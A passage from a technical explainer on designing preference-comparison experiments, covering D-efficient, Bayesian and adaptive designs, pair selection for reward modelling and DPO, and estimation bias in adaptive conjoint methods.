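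These figures assume that the three features are the only ones that matter. If the analyst has missed a feature, a few designed pairs won't remove the resulting bias. In an earlier example, length got a weight of 1.53 instead of zero because the analyst had not recorded correctness. If the analyst adds 100 pairs in which length and correctness vary independently to 1,000 of those passive pairs, the estimate falls only to 1.34, because the passive pairs outnumber the designed ones.

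Fitting the designed pairs on their own can still reveal the problem. They would give length a weight of about zero, with a standard error of 0.2, and the gap between that and 1.53 is far too large to be chance. It therefore makes sense to fit the two sets of pairs separately first and combine them only if the weights roughly agree. Some difference in the overall size of the weights is harmless, since annotators may answer one kind of pair less consistently. The analyst can allow for this by letting the noise differ between the two sets while still assuming that the relative weights are the same.

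### When the guesses are wrong

Searching for a D-efficient design requires guesses at the weights the experiment is meant to estimate. These may come from a pilot study, earlier research or experts' judgment. Developers could also estimate them from passive pairs, but those estimates may include the effects of correlated features.

In the running example, the analyst dropped one pair because all three weights were 1. The next table compares the two designs for other true weights.

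| True weights (length, tone, correctness) | D-error, all four pairs | D-error without (+1, +1, +1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 6.8/N | 6.1/N | −11% |
| (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 5.0/N | 5.2/N | +3% |
| (0, 0, 0) | 4.0/N | 4.8/N | +19% |
| (1, −1, 1) | 6.8/N | 9.9/N | +46% |

If the weights are equal, dropping the pair helps only when each weight is above about 0.68. The worst case in the table occurs when the analyst assumes the wrong sign for a weight. If annotators in fact prefer hedged answers, the analyst has kept the pair whose outcome is nearly certain, (−1, +1, −1), and dropped one that is informative.

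A Bayesian efficient design deals with this by averaging the D-error over a range of plausible weights. Suppose the analyst is sure about length and correctness but gives some probability to a tone weight of −1 instead of +1. Using all four pairs gives a lower average D-error once that probability exceeds 19%. Analysts may well be unsure enough about whether annotators like a confident tone for this to matter, but hardly anyone would expect annotators to prefer wrong answers.

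The evidence on larger designs is mixed. Huber and Zwerina found that gains were smaller but still substantial when their guesses were badly wrong. Walker, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *D-efficient or deficient?*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They simulated choices between two ways to travel that differ in time and cost, to estimate how many dollars people would pay to save an hour. Time and cost had eight levels each, and every design had 200 choice tasks. They built the efficient designs on a guess of $20 an hour, then tried true values from $0 to $100.

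The D-efficient design was best when the true value was between $10 and $30, although most of the other designs were not far behind. Below $5 and above $40 it was the worst of the main designs, and above $50 its estimates became very imprecise. In nearly all the tasks the search chose, someone with a value of $20 an hour would find the two options about equal. A person who would pay $60 would find almost all of these choices easy, and none of them shows whether the value is $60 or $80.

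A Bayesian design with a wide range of guesses performed well up to about $80, roughly as far as random and orthogonal designs did. Walker and colleagues also tested pilot studies, using the first 50 or 200 of 1,000 responses to estimate the weights and then designing the remaining tasks from those estimates. For moderate true values, this did worse than collecting all 1,000 responses with a design that assumed zero weights, particularly after they removed tasks in which one option was both faster and cheaper.

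The best design overall was an orthogonal one from which Walker and colleagues had removed tasks where one option was better on every feature. It came close to the efficient designs near $20 and was the most reliable above $50. To build it, they needed to know only that people prefer to save time and money, not how strongly. The (+1, +1, +1) pair is the same kind of task, since one response is better on every feature. Removing it in the running example raised D-error when the weights were small, but Walker and colleagues were estimating a ratio of two weights. The removal makes comparisons between weights more precise even when the overall size of the weights becomes less certain. With three equal weights, it reduces the variance of the difference between any two by 25%, whatever their size.

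The two papers disagree partly because they studied different problems. With eight levels of time and eight of cost, a search can place almost every task near one exchange rate between time and money. It has much less freedom to concentrate tasks around a wrong guess when features have two or three levels. Walker and colleagues also tested a real design from a Danish study of when commuters leave for work, which had several features with three or four levels each. When the true weight on arriving early or late was far from the guess, standard errors rose by as much as 200%, but a random design did about as badly. They advise using efficient designs only when the guesses are excellent. That advice is probably too strict for written responses with a few levels per feature, although the case for removing one-sided pairs is stronger than the case for fine-tuning the rest.

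An analyst can also update the guesses during data collection as evidence comes in. Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues' review of earlier work reports that updating improves efficiency but complicates data collection, and choosing pairs to balance one person's earlier answers can introduce bias.

### Harder choices and less consistent answers

Everything so far assumes that the design has no effect on how people choose. But evenly matched responses, which are the most informative, are also the hardest to choose between. People may get tired, answer carelessly or look for a shortcut.

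*Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (Louviere, Islam and colleagues, 2008) reports 44 experiments on two kinds of product, which varied the number of features and how much the options differed. Respondents answered less consistently as the statistical efficiency of the design rose, regardless of the number of features, and even after the researchers allowed for differences in people's tastes.

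In the logit model, less consistent choices mean smaller log-odds. Suppose that dropping (+1, +1, +1) in the running example makes annotators less attentive, so that all the log-odds shrink by the same proportion. A reduction of about 7% would cancel the 11% gain in D-error. As a rough rule for other designs, when choices are close to even, the information about relative weights falls with the square of consistency. A design calculated to need 10% fewer respondents loses its advantage if consistency falls by 5%, and one calculated to need 50% fewer loses it if consistency falls by 29%. Small calculated gains are therefore hardly worth pursuing if the pairs become noticeably harder.

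Other studies suggest that efficient designs can still be the better choice. *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments* (Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues, 2016) reviews several of them. In 2005, Viney, Savage and Louviere compared orthogonal, random and utility-balanced designs for choices about health care. The estimated weights did not depend on the design, but answers to the utility-balanced design were more random. In a 2011 experiment on air travel with real respondents, Michiel Bliemer and John Rose found that efficient designs gave smaller standard errors than an orthogonal one, even after any loss of consistency. They suspected that the orthogonal design had produced more consistent answers because more of its choices had an obviously better option.

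Less consistent choices reduce precision, but more data can make up for that. A design that changed what people pay attention to would be a bigger problem. Ribeiro and colleagues looked for signs of this by testing whether some set of weights could correctly predict all of a participant's choices. Linear programming can detect this condition, which they call perfect separation.

Some separation happens by chance, at a rate that depends on the design. For example, two features with two levels each make four possible products. If a participant compares four particular pairs of these products, there are 16 possible patterns of answers, and 8 of them fit some set of weights. With all six possible pairs, there are 64 patterns, and still only 8 fit. Someone who answers at random would seem perfectly predictable 50% of the time with the first design and 12.5% of the time with the second. To allow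 for this, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of random answers to each of their designs.

The data came from Australian web panels on four topics: carbon taxes, solar panels, flights and pizza delivery. Each topic had 32 or 33 designs, with roughly 50 participants per design. In the carbon and solar data, perfect separation was more common when the options in a choice set differed on more features, even after adjustment for the rate expected from random answers. The flight and pizza data showed a relationship in the same direction, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. After the adjustment, most of the differences between named types of design were no longer statistically significant.

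Ribeiro and colleagues think that some designs make it easier to choose by a simple rule. When every option has a different level of every feature, a participant can answer each question by looking at one feature, such as by always choosing the lowest price. They cite work by Louviere, who found substantial numbers of people doing this and linked it to designs that are optimal in theory. At best, this behaviour affects only the precision of the weights, but it could also bias them.

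Perfect separation is indirect evidence for this explanation, because a participant would also be perfectly predictable if they weighed every feature carefully and made no mistakes, or if they truly cared only about price. The random assignment of participants to designs within each topic points towards the design, since differences in taste should average out.

Differences between people may partly explain how efficient designs could make people both less consistent and more predictable. If each person follows a simple rule but the rules differ, their pooled answers will look noisy even though each individual's answers do not. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Louviere and colleagues still found lower consistency after allowing for differences in taste.

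For reward models, the shortcut to worry about is probably judging by length, because annotators can see at a glance which response is longer, while checking correctness takes effort. Length differs in all four orthogonal pairs, so a tired annotator could answer every question by length alone. The estimated weight on length would then be accurate for these choices but too high for annotators who read carefully. However, these experiments described products in short lists of features, while annotators have to find the differences between two written responses themselves. That could make shortcuts more tempting or the differences harder to notice, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

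*A comparison of partial profile designs for discrete choice experiments* examines one remedy, which is to hold some features constant in each choice set to discourage decisions based on a single feature. If two responses have the same length, the annotator has to choose on some other basis. Such a pair provides no information about the weight of length, but the overlap helps the analyst estimate interactions between features.

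An analyst can check whether a design makes annotators less consistent by showing some of them the same pairs twice, in a different order and some time apart, and comparing how often they change their answers under each design. A few one-sided pairs are also worth keeping. They help determine the overall size of the weights, and an annotator who often prefers the short, hedged, wrong response is probably not paying attention.

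## Selecting pairs from responses a model has already written

The searches in the previous section choose combinations of features, and someone then has to supply responses that have them. A developer can avoid this by having a language model write many ordinary responses, then choosing which pairs annotators compare. Generating a response costs far less than paying a person to judge it. Eight responses to one prompt make 28 pairs, so even a modest pool contains far more pairs than most developers could afford to label.

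Han and colleagues contrast this approach with the usual practice of generating a few responses to each prompt and labelling either one pair or all of them. They choose every pair before labelling starts, because organising annotators around one large batch is easier than waiting for answers before choosing the next pair.

These methods usually describe each response by its embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text, rather than by named features such as length or tone. The difference vector is one response's embedding minus the other's. The information matrix has the same form as before, but each weight now belongs to an unnamed coordinate of the embedding, and there may be thousands of these.

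### Early methods

Two papers from 2024 applied classical optimal design to this problem. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues choose which questions to send to annotators, who rate or rank a fixed list of answers to each. Their method maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which is equivalent to minimising D-error. They prove that this also minimises uncertainty about the question the model predicts worst.

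In one of their examples, only one of many questions has an answer with a certain feature. With 1,000 questions, uniform sampling would give that question about 0.1% of the labels. The optimal design gives it half, however many other questions there are, because no other question provides information about that feature.

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, minimise a worst-case loss instead. This loss is the largest gap in true reward, over all prompts, between the best response and the one with the highest learned reward. They prove that with T labels and d-dimensional embeddings, the loss is at most of order d/√T, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. They also point out that comparing two excellent responses is of little use if their embeddings are almost the same.

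The number of labels needed for a given guarantee therefore grows with the square of d. The theorem also applies only with at least d² labels, which is 16,384 for 128 coordinates and almost 17 million for the 4,096 coordinates of LLaMA 7B. These are worst-case guarantees, so the method may need fewer labels in practice, but they help explain why developers might compress embeddings before choosing pairs.

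### A criterion based on the final language model

Han and colleagues choose pairs for the quality of the language model that training produces. The training method they study, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model because it defines the reward of a response as

τ × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model),

where τ is again the price of moving away from the starting model. If τ is 0.1, a response that training makes ten times more probable has a reward 0.23 higher than one whose probability stays the same. Training adjusts the model until these rewards fit the annotators' choices under the Bradley-Terry formula.

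A sampling design gives each pair e in the pool a probability q_e, and the developer draws n pairs with these probabilities. Let g_e be the list of how much the pair's reward difference changes with each parameter of the model. When the reward is linear in the embedding, g_e is just τ times the difference between the two embeddings. The information matrix of the design is

S = Σ q_e g_e g_eᵀ.

Unlike the earlier matrix M, S leaves out the factor p(1 − p). Han and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded, so this factor can't get arbitrarily close to zero, and omitting it changes only the constants in their results. Without the factor, their method does not favor pairs of equally attractive responses.

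Their criterion comes from combining two approximations:

1. Suppose that training leaves the parameters off by Δ. The resulting loss of quality, measured by average true reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is roughly proportional to ΔᵀFΔ. In the linear case, F is the covariance matrix of the embeddings of a model's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. An error in one direction costs little if the model's responses hardly differ in that direction.
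2. With n labels, the covariance of Δ is roughly proportional to S⁻¹/n.

Together they give an expected loss of quality roughly proportional to

trace(F S⁻¹) / n.

The developer chooses the probabilities q_e that minimise this trace. If F were the identity matrix, the trace would equal A-error up to a constant factor. F gives more weight to precision in the directions where the language model's responses vary most.

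Strictly, F and S should describe the best achievable language model, which nobody knows before training. Han and colleagues use the starting model instead, since the penalty keeps the trained model near it. They prove that the resulting design's trace is within a constant factor of the lowest possible trace, though the factor depends on how far the starting model is from the best achievable one.

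The upper bound mentioned earlier means that, with enough labels, the loss of quality after DPO is very likely to be at most a constant times trace(F S⁻¹)/n. The lower bound means that any method of fitting the same kind of model to the same choices has a loss, averaged over plausible true parameters, of at least another constant times an average of the same quantity. A better training method therefore can't fully make up for a design with a very large trace. But the two constants differ, so the bounds don't show which of two designs with similar traces is better.

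The proofs also require enough variety in the pool. For every prompt and every direction the model must learn, the pool must contain two responses that differ in that direction, and the design must select such pairs with high enough probability. If the responses are near-duplicates, collecting more labels will not help.

### Tests on simulated choices and language models

Han and colleagues first simulated choices from known rewards so they could calculate the true loss of quality. They compared their design with one based on the true parameters, with uniform sampling of pairs, and with pairs drawn according to how likely the starting model was to write each response. The last method is the closest to passive collection. Their design did almost as well as the one based on the true parameters. Uniform sampling needed more labels. Sampling by the starting model's probabilities did poorly, and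 in one simulation it hardly improved with more labels. The starting model gave a few responses much higher probability than the rest, so this method kept comparing the same ones. The advantage of Han and colleagues' design might be smaller for a language model with more varied output.

For real language models, they use the network's internal state at the last token of a response as its embedding. They then find the probabilities with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly finds the pair whose extra probability would reduce the criterion fastest and shifts some probability to it. Because the problem is convex, this search can't get stuck at a poor design the way the exchange algorithm can.

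They tested the method on GPT-2-large, after training it on IMDb film reviews, and used a sentiment classifier as the reward. In the first task, they generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and compared 175 selected pairs with the first 175 pairs. In the second, they generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts, selected one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt, and compared these with pairs made from the first two responses. They repeated the first task 30 times and the second 80 times, with new responses each time, and trained models with seven values of τ from 0.05 to 5. In both tasks, the selected pairs gave a better trade-off between reward and distance from the starting model.

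These comparisons are fair because the first pairs in a freshly generated pool are much like a random sample. The second task also directly tests whether it helps to generate more responses than annotators will judge.

The test on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data was larger but less direct. The pool contained 160,800 pairs that annotators had already labelled. Each example had only one pair of responses, so the method chose among existing pairs instead of forming new ones. Han and colleagues compressed the embeddings to 128 coordinates, selected 80,400 or 96,480 pairs (50% or 60% of the pool), and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on them. GPT-4.1 then compared the model's responses to 500 test prompts with the responses annotators had preferred. At both dataset sizes and all three sampling temperatures, the model trained on selected pairs had a higher win rate than one trained on the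 first pairs in the pool.

This evidence is weaker than six independent wins would be, because the three temperatures test the same trained models. The first half of the dataset may also differ from the rest, for instance in its mix of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, so the selected pairs may have done better partly because they came from the whole pool. A random sample of the same size would have been a better comparison.

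In another experiment on HH-RLHF data, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) found that a D-optimal design that chose all its pairs in advance did well early on but then improved little, because it didn't use the labels it had collected.

### From embedding coordinates to named features

A developer can improve a language model without knowing how much length or tone matters to annotators. To attribute annotators' choices to named features like these, the developer has to convert the weights on the embedding's coordinates into weights on the features. This is possible only if the features can be read off the embedding and the reward is close to linear in it.

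Even then, the named features need to be specified together. Suppose an embedding has coordinates u and v, the reward is u + v, and length is u. If tone is v, the reward is length plus tone, so length has a weight of 1. But if tone is u + v, the reward equals tone, so length has a weight of zero. A perfect design would determine the reward in both cases, but the weight of length depends on what else stays fixed when length changes, and the embedding doesn't specify that.

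Length and tone are probably fairly easy to detect from an embedding, but correctness may not be, as Movva and colleagues suspected. "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" might have very similar embeddings, and so a difference vector close to zero. The algorithm would then treat this pair as uninformative, even though the pair separates correctness from length and tone better than almost any other. Compressing the embedding could make this worse, since the usual method keeps the directions in which responses vary most.

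Some indirect evidence supports linearity. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) selected pairs by applying D-optimality to the last layer of a reward model, and their method outperformed most others. They conjecture that it worked because embeddings are already close to linear features, but they did not test this separately, and they note that the method needs informative embeddings. Liu and colleagues say that nobody has fully studied the quality of such approximations for neural reward models. An approximation could be good enough to choose useful pairs and still give misleading weights for individual features.

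### Combinations missing from the pool

Selection can change how often annotators see a combination of features, but it cannot add combinations that are missing from the pool. If no pair in the pool differs in some direction, S contains no information about that direction, whatever the probabilities q_e.

If the pool contains at least a few of the right pairs, selection can help a lot. In the running example, suppose that length, tone and correctness differ in every pair and that their weights are near zero. The next table compares 100 random pairs with the best 100 from the same pool, assuming the developer knows each response's features.

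| Correlation between features in the pool | Pairs in the pool | Pairs in which one feature opposes the other two | Standard error of a weight, 100 random pairs | Standard error of a weight, best 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 75 | about 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 7 or 8 | usually not identified | about 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 75 | usually not identified | 0.20 |
| 1 | any number | 0 | not identified | not identified |

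In the first row, the developer can choose 25 pairs of each of the four types, which gives an orthogonal design. These 100 labels are as informative as about 680 labels on random pairs. In the third row, a pool ten times larger makes up for the higher correlation without more labels. This is the main advantage for attribution of being able to generate many responses easily. But a larger pool won't help if the language model never writes a short correct answer alongside a long wrong one.

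Pairs with rare combinations of features may also be unusual in other ways. For example, when a long answer is wrong and a short one is correct, the long one may also ramble or contradict itself. Selection can remove the correlation between length and correctness, but not either one's correlation with features nobody has measured.

### Directions that matter only for attribution

A developer who selects pairs based on the quality of the final language model may also deliberately leave some weights imprecise. Suppose half of a model's responses are long but only 1% are hedged in tone, independently of length. The variances of these features are 0.25 and 0.0099, which are the diagonal entries of F. The developer can label N pairs that differ either only in length or only in tone, and each response in a pair is chosen about half the time.

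| Division of the pairs | Variance of the length weight | Variance of the tone weight | trace(F × covariance matrix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% length, 50% tone | 8/N | 8/N | 2.1/N |
| 83% length, 17% tone | 4.8/N | 24/N | 1.4/N |

The second division minimises the criterion. It lowers the expected loss of quality by about 31% but triples the variance of the tone weight. That is sensible if the only aim is to improve this language model, because the model rarely writes hedged responses. But it is a poor choice for testing whether a confident tone sways annotators, or for training a reward model that will later score responses from a model that hedges more often.

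Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar criterion in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. They note that some errors in the reward have little effect on the resulting language model, and their method removes directions that have no effect. For attribution, the developer should replace F with a matrix that reflects the question. The criterion could be the variance of the difference between the weights of length and correctness if the goal is to compare them, as in a C-efficient design.

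### Running the selection on named features

The same algorithm could work directly with named features. None of these papers tests this version, so the following procedure is an inference from their methods:

1. Generate many responses to each prompt.
2. Score every response on each named feature, by counting words for length and using a classifier or a language model for tone and correctness. An analysis of measurable preferences, like that of Movva and colleagues, could suggest features to include.
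3. Subtract the scores within each possible pair to get its difference vector.
4. Check whether the matrix for the whole pool has full rank. If it does not, no selection can identify all the weights.
5. Use Frank–Wolfe to minimise D-error or the variance of a particular comparison, and draw the pairs for annotators from the resulting probabilities.

With ten features, the matrix has only ten rows and columns, so this calculation is much easier than one with thousands of coordinates. The developer can also see which combinations are missing.

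The method of Du and colleagues suggests how to allow for features outside the main list. Their aim was to learn human preferences from the choices of language models acting as judges, which may be biased. They divide the information matrix into a block A for the weights of interest, a block D for the judge's bias and a block C for the relationship between the two. The information left about the weights of interest is

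A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ.

To adapt this, the developer could put the named features in A and other measured properties of the text in D. If each block contains one feature and the two have a correlation of ρ, then 1 − ρ² of the information remains, or 19% when ρ is 0.9. The algorithm would therefore favour pairs in which a named feature changes without the other properties changing.

In tests on Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, choosing pairs by this adjusted information reduced Du and colleagues' main measure of loss by 29.1% compared with a design that ignored the judge's bias when choosing pairs. Accuracy in predicting human choices rose only from 58.21% to 58.27%.

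Deciding what to put in D is difficult. Du and colleagues ran a simulation in which the judge had a constant bias toward one side. When they left the bias out of the model, the average loss, adjusted for sample size, was 27.6. Including it reduced the loss to 0.70, and adding an unnecessary second bias term raised it only to 0.76. But with enough terms to reproduce any pattern in the judge's choices, the loss rose to 4.0, because those choices then provided no information about human preferences. Similarly, if length is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, adjusting for the whole embedding would leave no information about length, so the developer would have to adjust for a shorter list.

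Classifier errors are a more practical problem, because selection concentrates them. Suppose one response in each pair is correct, the correct one is longer in 95% of pairs, and a classifier identifies the correct one 90% of the time, regardless of length. The classifier will label the shorter response as correct in 14% of pairs, rightly in 4.5% and wrongly in 9.5%. If the developer selects these pairs to separate length from correctness, the correct response will actually be the longer one in about two-thirds of them. An annotator who chooses the correct response in such a pair will appear to have preferred length to correctness. Before using the selected pairs to estimate weights, the developer should therefore have people check which responses are correct. This takes much less work than checking the whole pool.

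## Adaptive designs that use earlier answers

A D-efficient design relies on guessing the weights in advance. An adaptive design uses each answer to improve the guess, so later pairs can suit the annotators better than earlier ones.

Suppose again that annotators care only about correctness, with a weight of 3. The outcomes of the four orthogonal pairs are then nearly certain, so they give little information about length or tone. An analyst who notices this after 40 pairs can switch to pairs whose responses are both correct or both wrong but still differ in length and tone.

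| Design, 200 pairs in total | Standard error, length | Standard error, correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal pairs throughout | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 40 orthogonal pairs, then 160 matched on correctness | 0.15 | 0.74 |

An adaptive design still needs a stated goal, because the switch halves the uncertainty about length but leaves correctness poorly measured. There is also about a one in seven chance that the correct response wins all 40 early pairs, in which case the weight on correctness has no finite estimate.

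Analysts can adapt comparison pairs to a whole group or to each person. Adapting to individuals helps most when people differ, because a pair that is informative about someone who checks facts may be useless for someone who always picks the longer answer. But one person rarely answers enough questions for analysts to estimate the weight they give every feature from their choices alone.

### Narrowing down one person's weights

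Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, track every set of weights that fits a person's answers so far. They assume that the analyst already knows which level of each feature the person likes least, for instance from warm-up questions, so no weight is negative and the weights can be scaled to add up to 100. The possible sets of weights form a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides. Each question divides it in two, and the answer rules out one of the parts.

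For a choice between two options, the method repeats these steps:

1. Find the centre of the polyhedron and its longest axis, the direction in which the weights are least certain.
2. Find the two points where this axis meets the boundary. Each point is a complete set of weights.
3. For each of these two sets of weights, find an option that would appeal to a person who had them, such that the slice between the two options passes close to the centre.
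4. Show the person both options and keep the part of the polyhedron that fits the answer.

If all the remaining weights are equally likely and a question splits them into shares π and 1 − π, the expected share left after the answer is π² + (1 − π)². This is smallest when π is one half, so a good question is one the person seems equally likely to answer either way. This criterion also rules out questions in which one option is better on every feature, since everyone would give the same answer. Cutting across the longest axis of the polyhedron of remaining weights keeps it from becoming long and thin, which would leave one combination of weights very uncertain.

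With three features (length, tone and correctness), the polyhedron starts as a triangle. The table shows two questions put to an annotator, each of which happens to cut the remaining region exactly in half.

| Question | Answer | What the answer implies | Share of possibilities left | Average of the remaining weights (length, tone, correctness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 100% | (33, 33, 33) |
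| Long and wrong, or short and correct, in the same tone | Short and correct | Correctness outweighs length | 50% | (17, 33, 50) |
| Long, confident and wrong, or short, hedged and correct | Short, hedged and correct | Correctness outweighs length and tone together | 25% | (17, 17, 67) |

Toubia and colleagues use the analytic centre, a point well inside all the boundaries, as their estimate instead of the simple average in the table. An analyst can also collect data with the adaptive questions and then estimate the weights with a standard choice model.

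The only useful question left in this example is whether length outweighs tone. If it does, the answers still can't distinguish weights of (10, 5, 85) from (25, 20, 55), because error-free annotators with either set would make the same choice in every possible pair. Features with more levels, such as four different lengths, allow finer distinctions between weights. Because the weights are scaled to sum to 100, the method estimates only their relative sizes, not how consistently the person chooses.

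The researchers tried the method on the design of executive education programmes, where 354 people answered questions over the web by choosing among four options. In simulations, they compared it with random questions, orthogonal designs, and designs customised in advance for the whole group. The method did especially well when people differed a lot and had strong preferences.

### When an answer is a mistake

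The 2004 method assumes every answer is correct. Suppose the annotator's true weights are (10, 10, 80), but they slip on the second question and pick the long, confident, wrong response. The method then rules out every correctness weight above 50, so the estimate can never reach 80, no matter how many questions follow. Someone who makes a mistake on 10% of questions has a 65% chance of making at least one in ten questions.

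In *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) report that the original method beat the alternatives when people made few errors but not when they made many. Their revised version makes weights that contradict an answer less probable without ruling them out. It assumes that a person picks the option they truly prefer with a fixed probability, say 90%. After each answer, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the probability of each set of weights by 0.9 if the set fits the answer and by 0.1 if it doesn't, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100%.

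In the example, the probability that correctness has a weight above 50 is 45% after the first answer. The slip cuts it to 8%. If the annotator then sees two more pairs of the same kind and answers both as intended, the probability rises to 45% and then to 88%.

The calculation gets harder as answers accumulate. Any subset of the answers might be mistaken, so after ten answers the full distribution is a mixture of up to 1,024 polyhedra, one for each subset the analyst might trust. The method chooses the next question using a weighted average of the polyhedra's centres and a single axis that summarises their longest axes. It can also include prior information about which weights are common in the population, which is useful when each person answers only a few questions.

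A fixed error rate is a simplification, since under the Bradley-Terry model people make fewer mistakes when one option is much better. Toubia and colleagues therefore simulated choices from a logistic model, which violates their fixed-rate assumption. They still found improvements in the settings where the original method had been weak. They also ran a field experiment with more than 2,200 wine consumers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, and describe the new questions as promising compared with existing methods.

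### Whether adapting biases the weights

When earlier answers determine which questions come next, errors in those answers also affect the choice. Hauser and Toubia studied this effect in adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA), a widely used commercial method, in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (2005). ACA asks people to rate how strongly they prefer one option to another, and picks each new pair so that the options seem about equally attractive to that person.

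Two features with true weights w₁ = 20 and w₂ = 10 illustrate their explanation. The respondent's answers are correct on average but include random error.

- The first question compares the two features, and the answer is w₁ − w₂ plus an error e.
- The second question measures whichever feature now looks less important, because that question seems the most evenly balanced. This answer is right on average.
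- The analyst works out the other weight by adding the difference found in the first question.

If feature 2 looks less important, its estimate is right on average, and the estimate for feature 1 includes e. But feature 2 is more likely to look less important when e is positive, so the estimate for feature 1 is too high on average. If feature 1 looks less important, e must have been strongly negative, which pushes up the estimate for feature 2. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, both weights come out 2.4 too high on average, at 22.4 and 12.4. This overstates the larger weight by 12% and the smaller one by 24%, so the estimated ratio is 1.8 to 1 instead of the true 2 to 1.

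Hauser and Toubia simulated the full method with 1,000 respondents who all had the same weights. Each answered 20 adaptive questions about a laptop bag with nine optional features and a price of $70 or $100.

| Feature | True weight | Average estimate | Excess | True willingness to pay | Estimated willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 10 | 11.8 | 18.1% | $15 | $15 |
| Price | 20 | 23.6 | 18.0% | $30 | $30 |
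| Logo | 30 | 34.0 | 13.3% | $45 | $43 |
| Closure | 40 | 45.0 | 12.4% | $60 | $57 |
| Mesh pocket | 50 | 55.4 | 10.8% | $75 | $70 |
| PDA holder | 60 | 66.7 | 11.2% | $90 | $85 |
| Cell phone holder | 70 | 77.4 | 10.6% | $105 | $98 |
| Colour | 80 | 88.7 | 10.8% | $120 | $113 |
| Size | 90 | 100.5 | 11.6% | $135 | $128 |
| Boot | 100 | 111.6 | 11.6% | $150 | $142 |

Price has one of the smaller weights, so its estimate is inflated by a larger percentage than most. The other features then seem to be worth too little money, and a manufacturer who could add the boot for $145 would wrongly leave it out. Comparisons between features would have been unaffected if every estimate had been too high by the same percentage.

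In the most convincing test of the explanation, the researchers kept the adaptive questions but replaced the simulated errors in the answers with new random ones. The questions were as evenly balanced as before but no longer depended on the errors in the data, and the bias disappeared. It also disappeared when they stopped using balance to select questions.

Liu, Otter and Allenby, in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* (2007), reply that the dependence can be ignored once the data are in, provided that the analysis follows the likelihood principle. This principle holds that the likelihood function contains everything the data reveal about the weights. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extend the argument to choices. If x₁, x₂, … are the pairs, y₁, y₂, … the answers and β the weights, the probability of the answers and of the later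 pairs is

P(y₁ | x₁, β) × Q(x₂ | x₁, y₁) × P(y₂ | x₂, β) × …

where Q is the rule that selects the next pair. The rule uses earlier pairs and answers but has no access to β, so Q is a constant and does not affect which weights fit best. The analyst can fit the usual choice model as if someone had fixed the pairs in advance.

The argument fails if the analyst discards answers that the rule used. If y₁ is left out of the data, the choice of the second pair becomes evidence about β, because some weights make the answers that lead to that pair more likely. The ordinary likelihood omits this evidence. Danaf and colleagues say this happened in Hauser and Toubia's simulation, which used respondents' initial ratings of each feature's importance to select questions but left those ratings out of the estimation.

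Missing data can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two-feature example uses every answer and is still biased. The papers partly address different questions. Danaf and colleagues ask whether estimates approach the truth as the sample grows, which can happen even if the estimates are biased in small samples. In the example, averaging the separate estimates for 1,000 identical respondents gives 22.4 and 12.4, because each person's estimate has the same bias. Fitting one model to all 2,000 answers gives very nearly 20 and 10.

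Pooling causes a different problem when people's weights differ. Suppose half of the annotators have weights of (10, 30), the other half have (30, 10), and nobody makes errors. The second question always asks about a person's less important feature, so every answer is 10. A single regression that treats everyone as identical then estimates both weights at 10, although both average 20. Hauser and Toubia found a similar effect in simulations with varied respondents, where the pooled weights were 41% lower than those from orthogonal questions. The solution is to let the weights differ between people and estimate them jointly from all the answers. In this example, each person's two answers are enough to recover their weights exactly.

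For attribution to annotators, the safest procedure is to start with pairs chosen without using anyone's answers, keep every later pair and answer, and fit a model that allows for differences in taste. Danaf, Guevara and Ben-Akiva (2023), in *A control-function correction for endogeneity in random coefficients models*, note that using each person's full history may be impractical because of missing data or heavy computation, and propose a correction for such cases. The likelihood argument also assumes that the choice model is right, so it can fail if the model omits a feature, such as a rambling style, that influences both the early answers and the choice of later pairs.

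Paired choices seem less vulnerable than ratings. Hauser and Toubia compared polyhedral choice questions with orthogonal ones and found no significant difference in relative bias. They also note that designs that adapt only between groups of people, for example from a pilot study to the main study, avoid the problem. This is reassuring for reward modelling, where the next pair usually depends on everyone's earlier answers. If developers assign pairs to annotators at random, an annotator's own taste has little influence on which pairs they see. A system that tailors pairs to each annotator and then trains one reward model on the pooled choices would be riskier.

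### Adaptive selection for reward models

In active reward modelling, developers alternate between collecting labels and retraining the reward model. *Reviving The Classics*, by Shen and colleagues, starts each round with 500 new prompts and ten responses to each, which gives 22,500 possible pairs. The D-optimal rule searches for the batch of pairs whose information matrix has the largest determinant. The matrix is calculated using the last layer of the current reward model as the features and that model's predictions as the choice probabilities. A second version adds the information from pairs labelled in earlier rounds, so it avoids collecting the same information twice.

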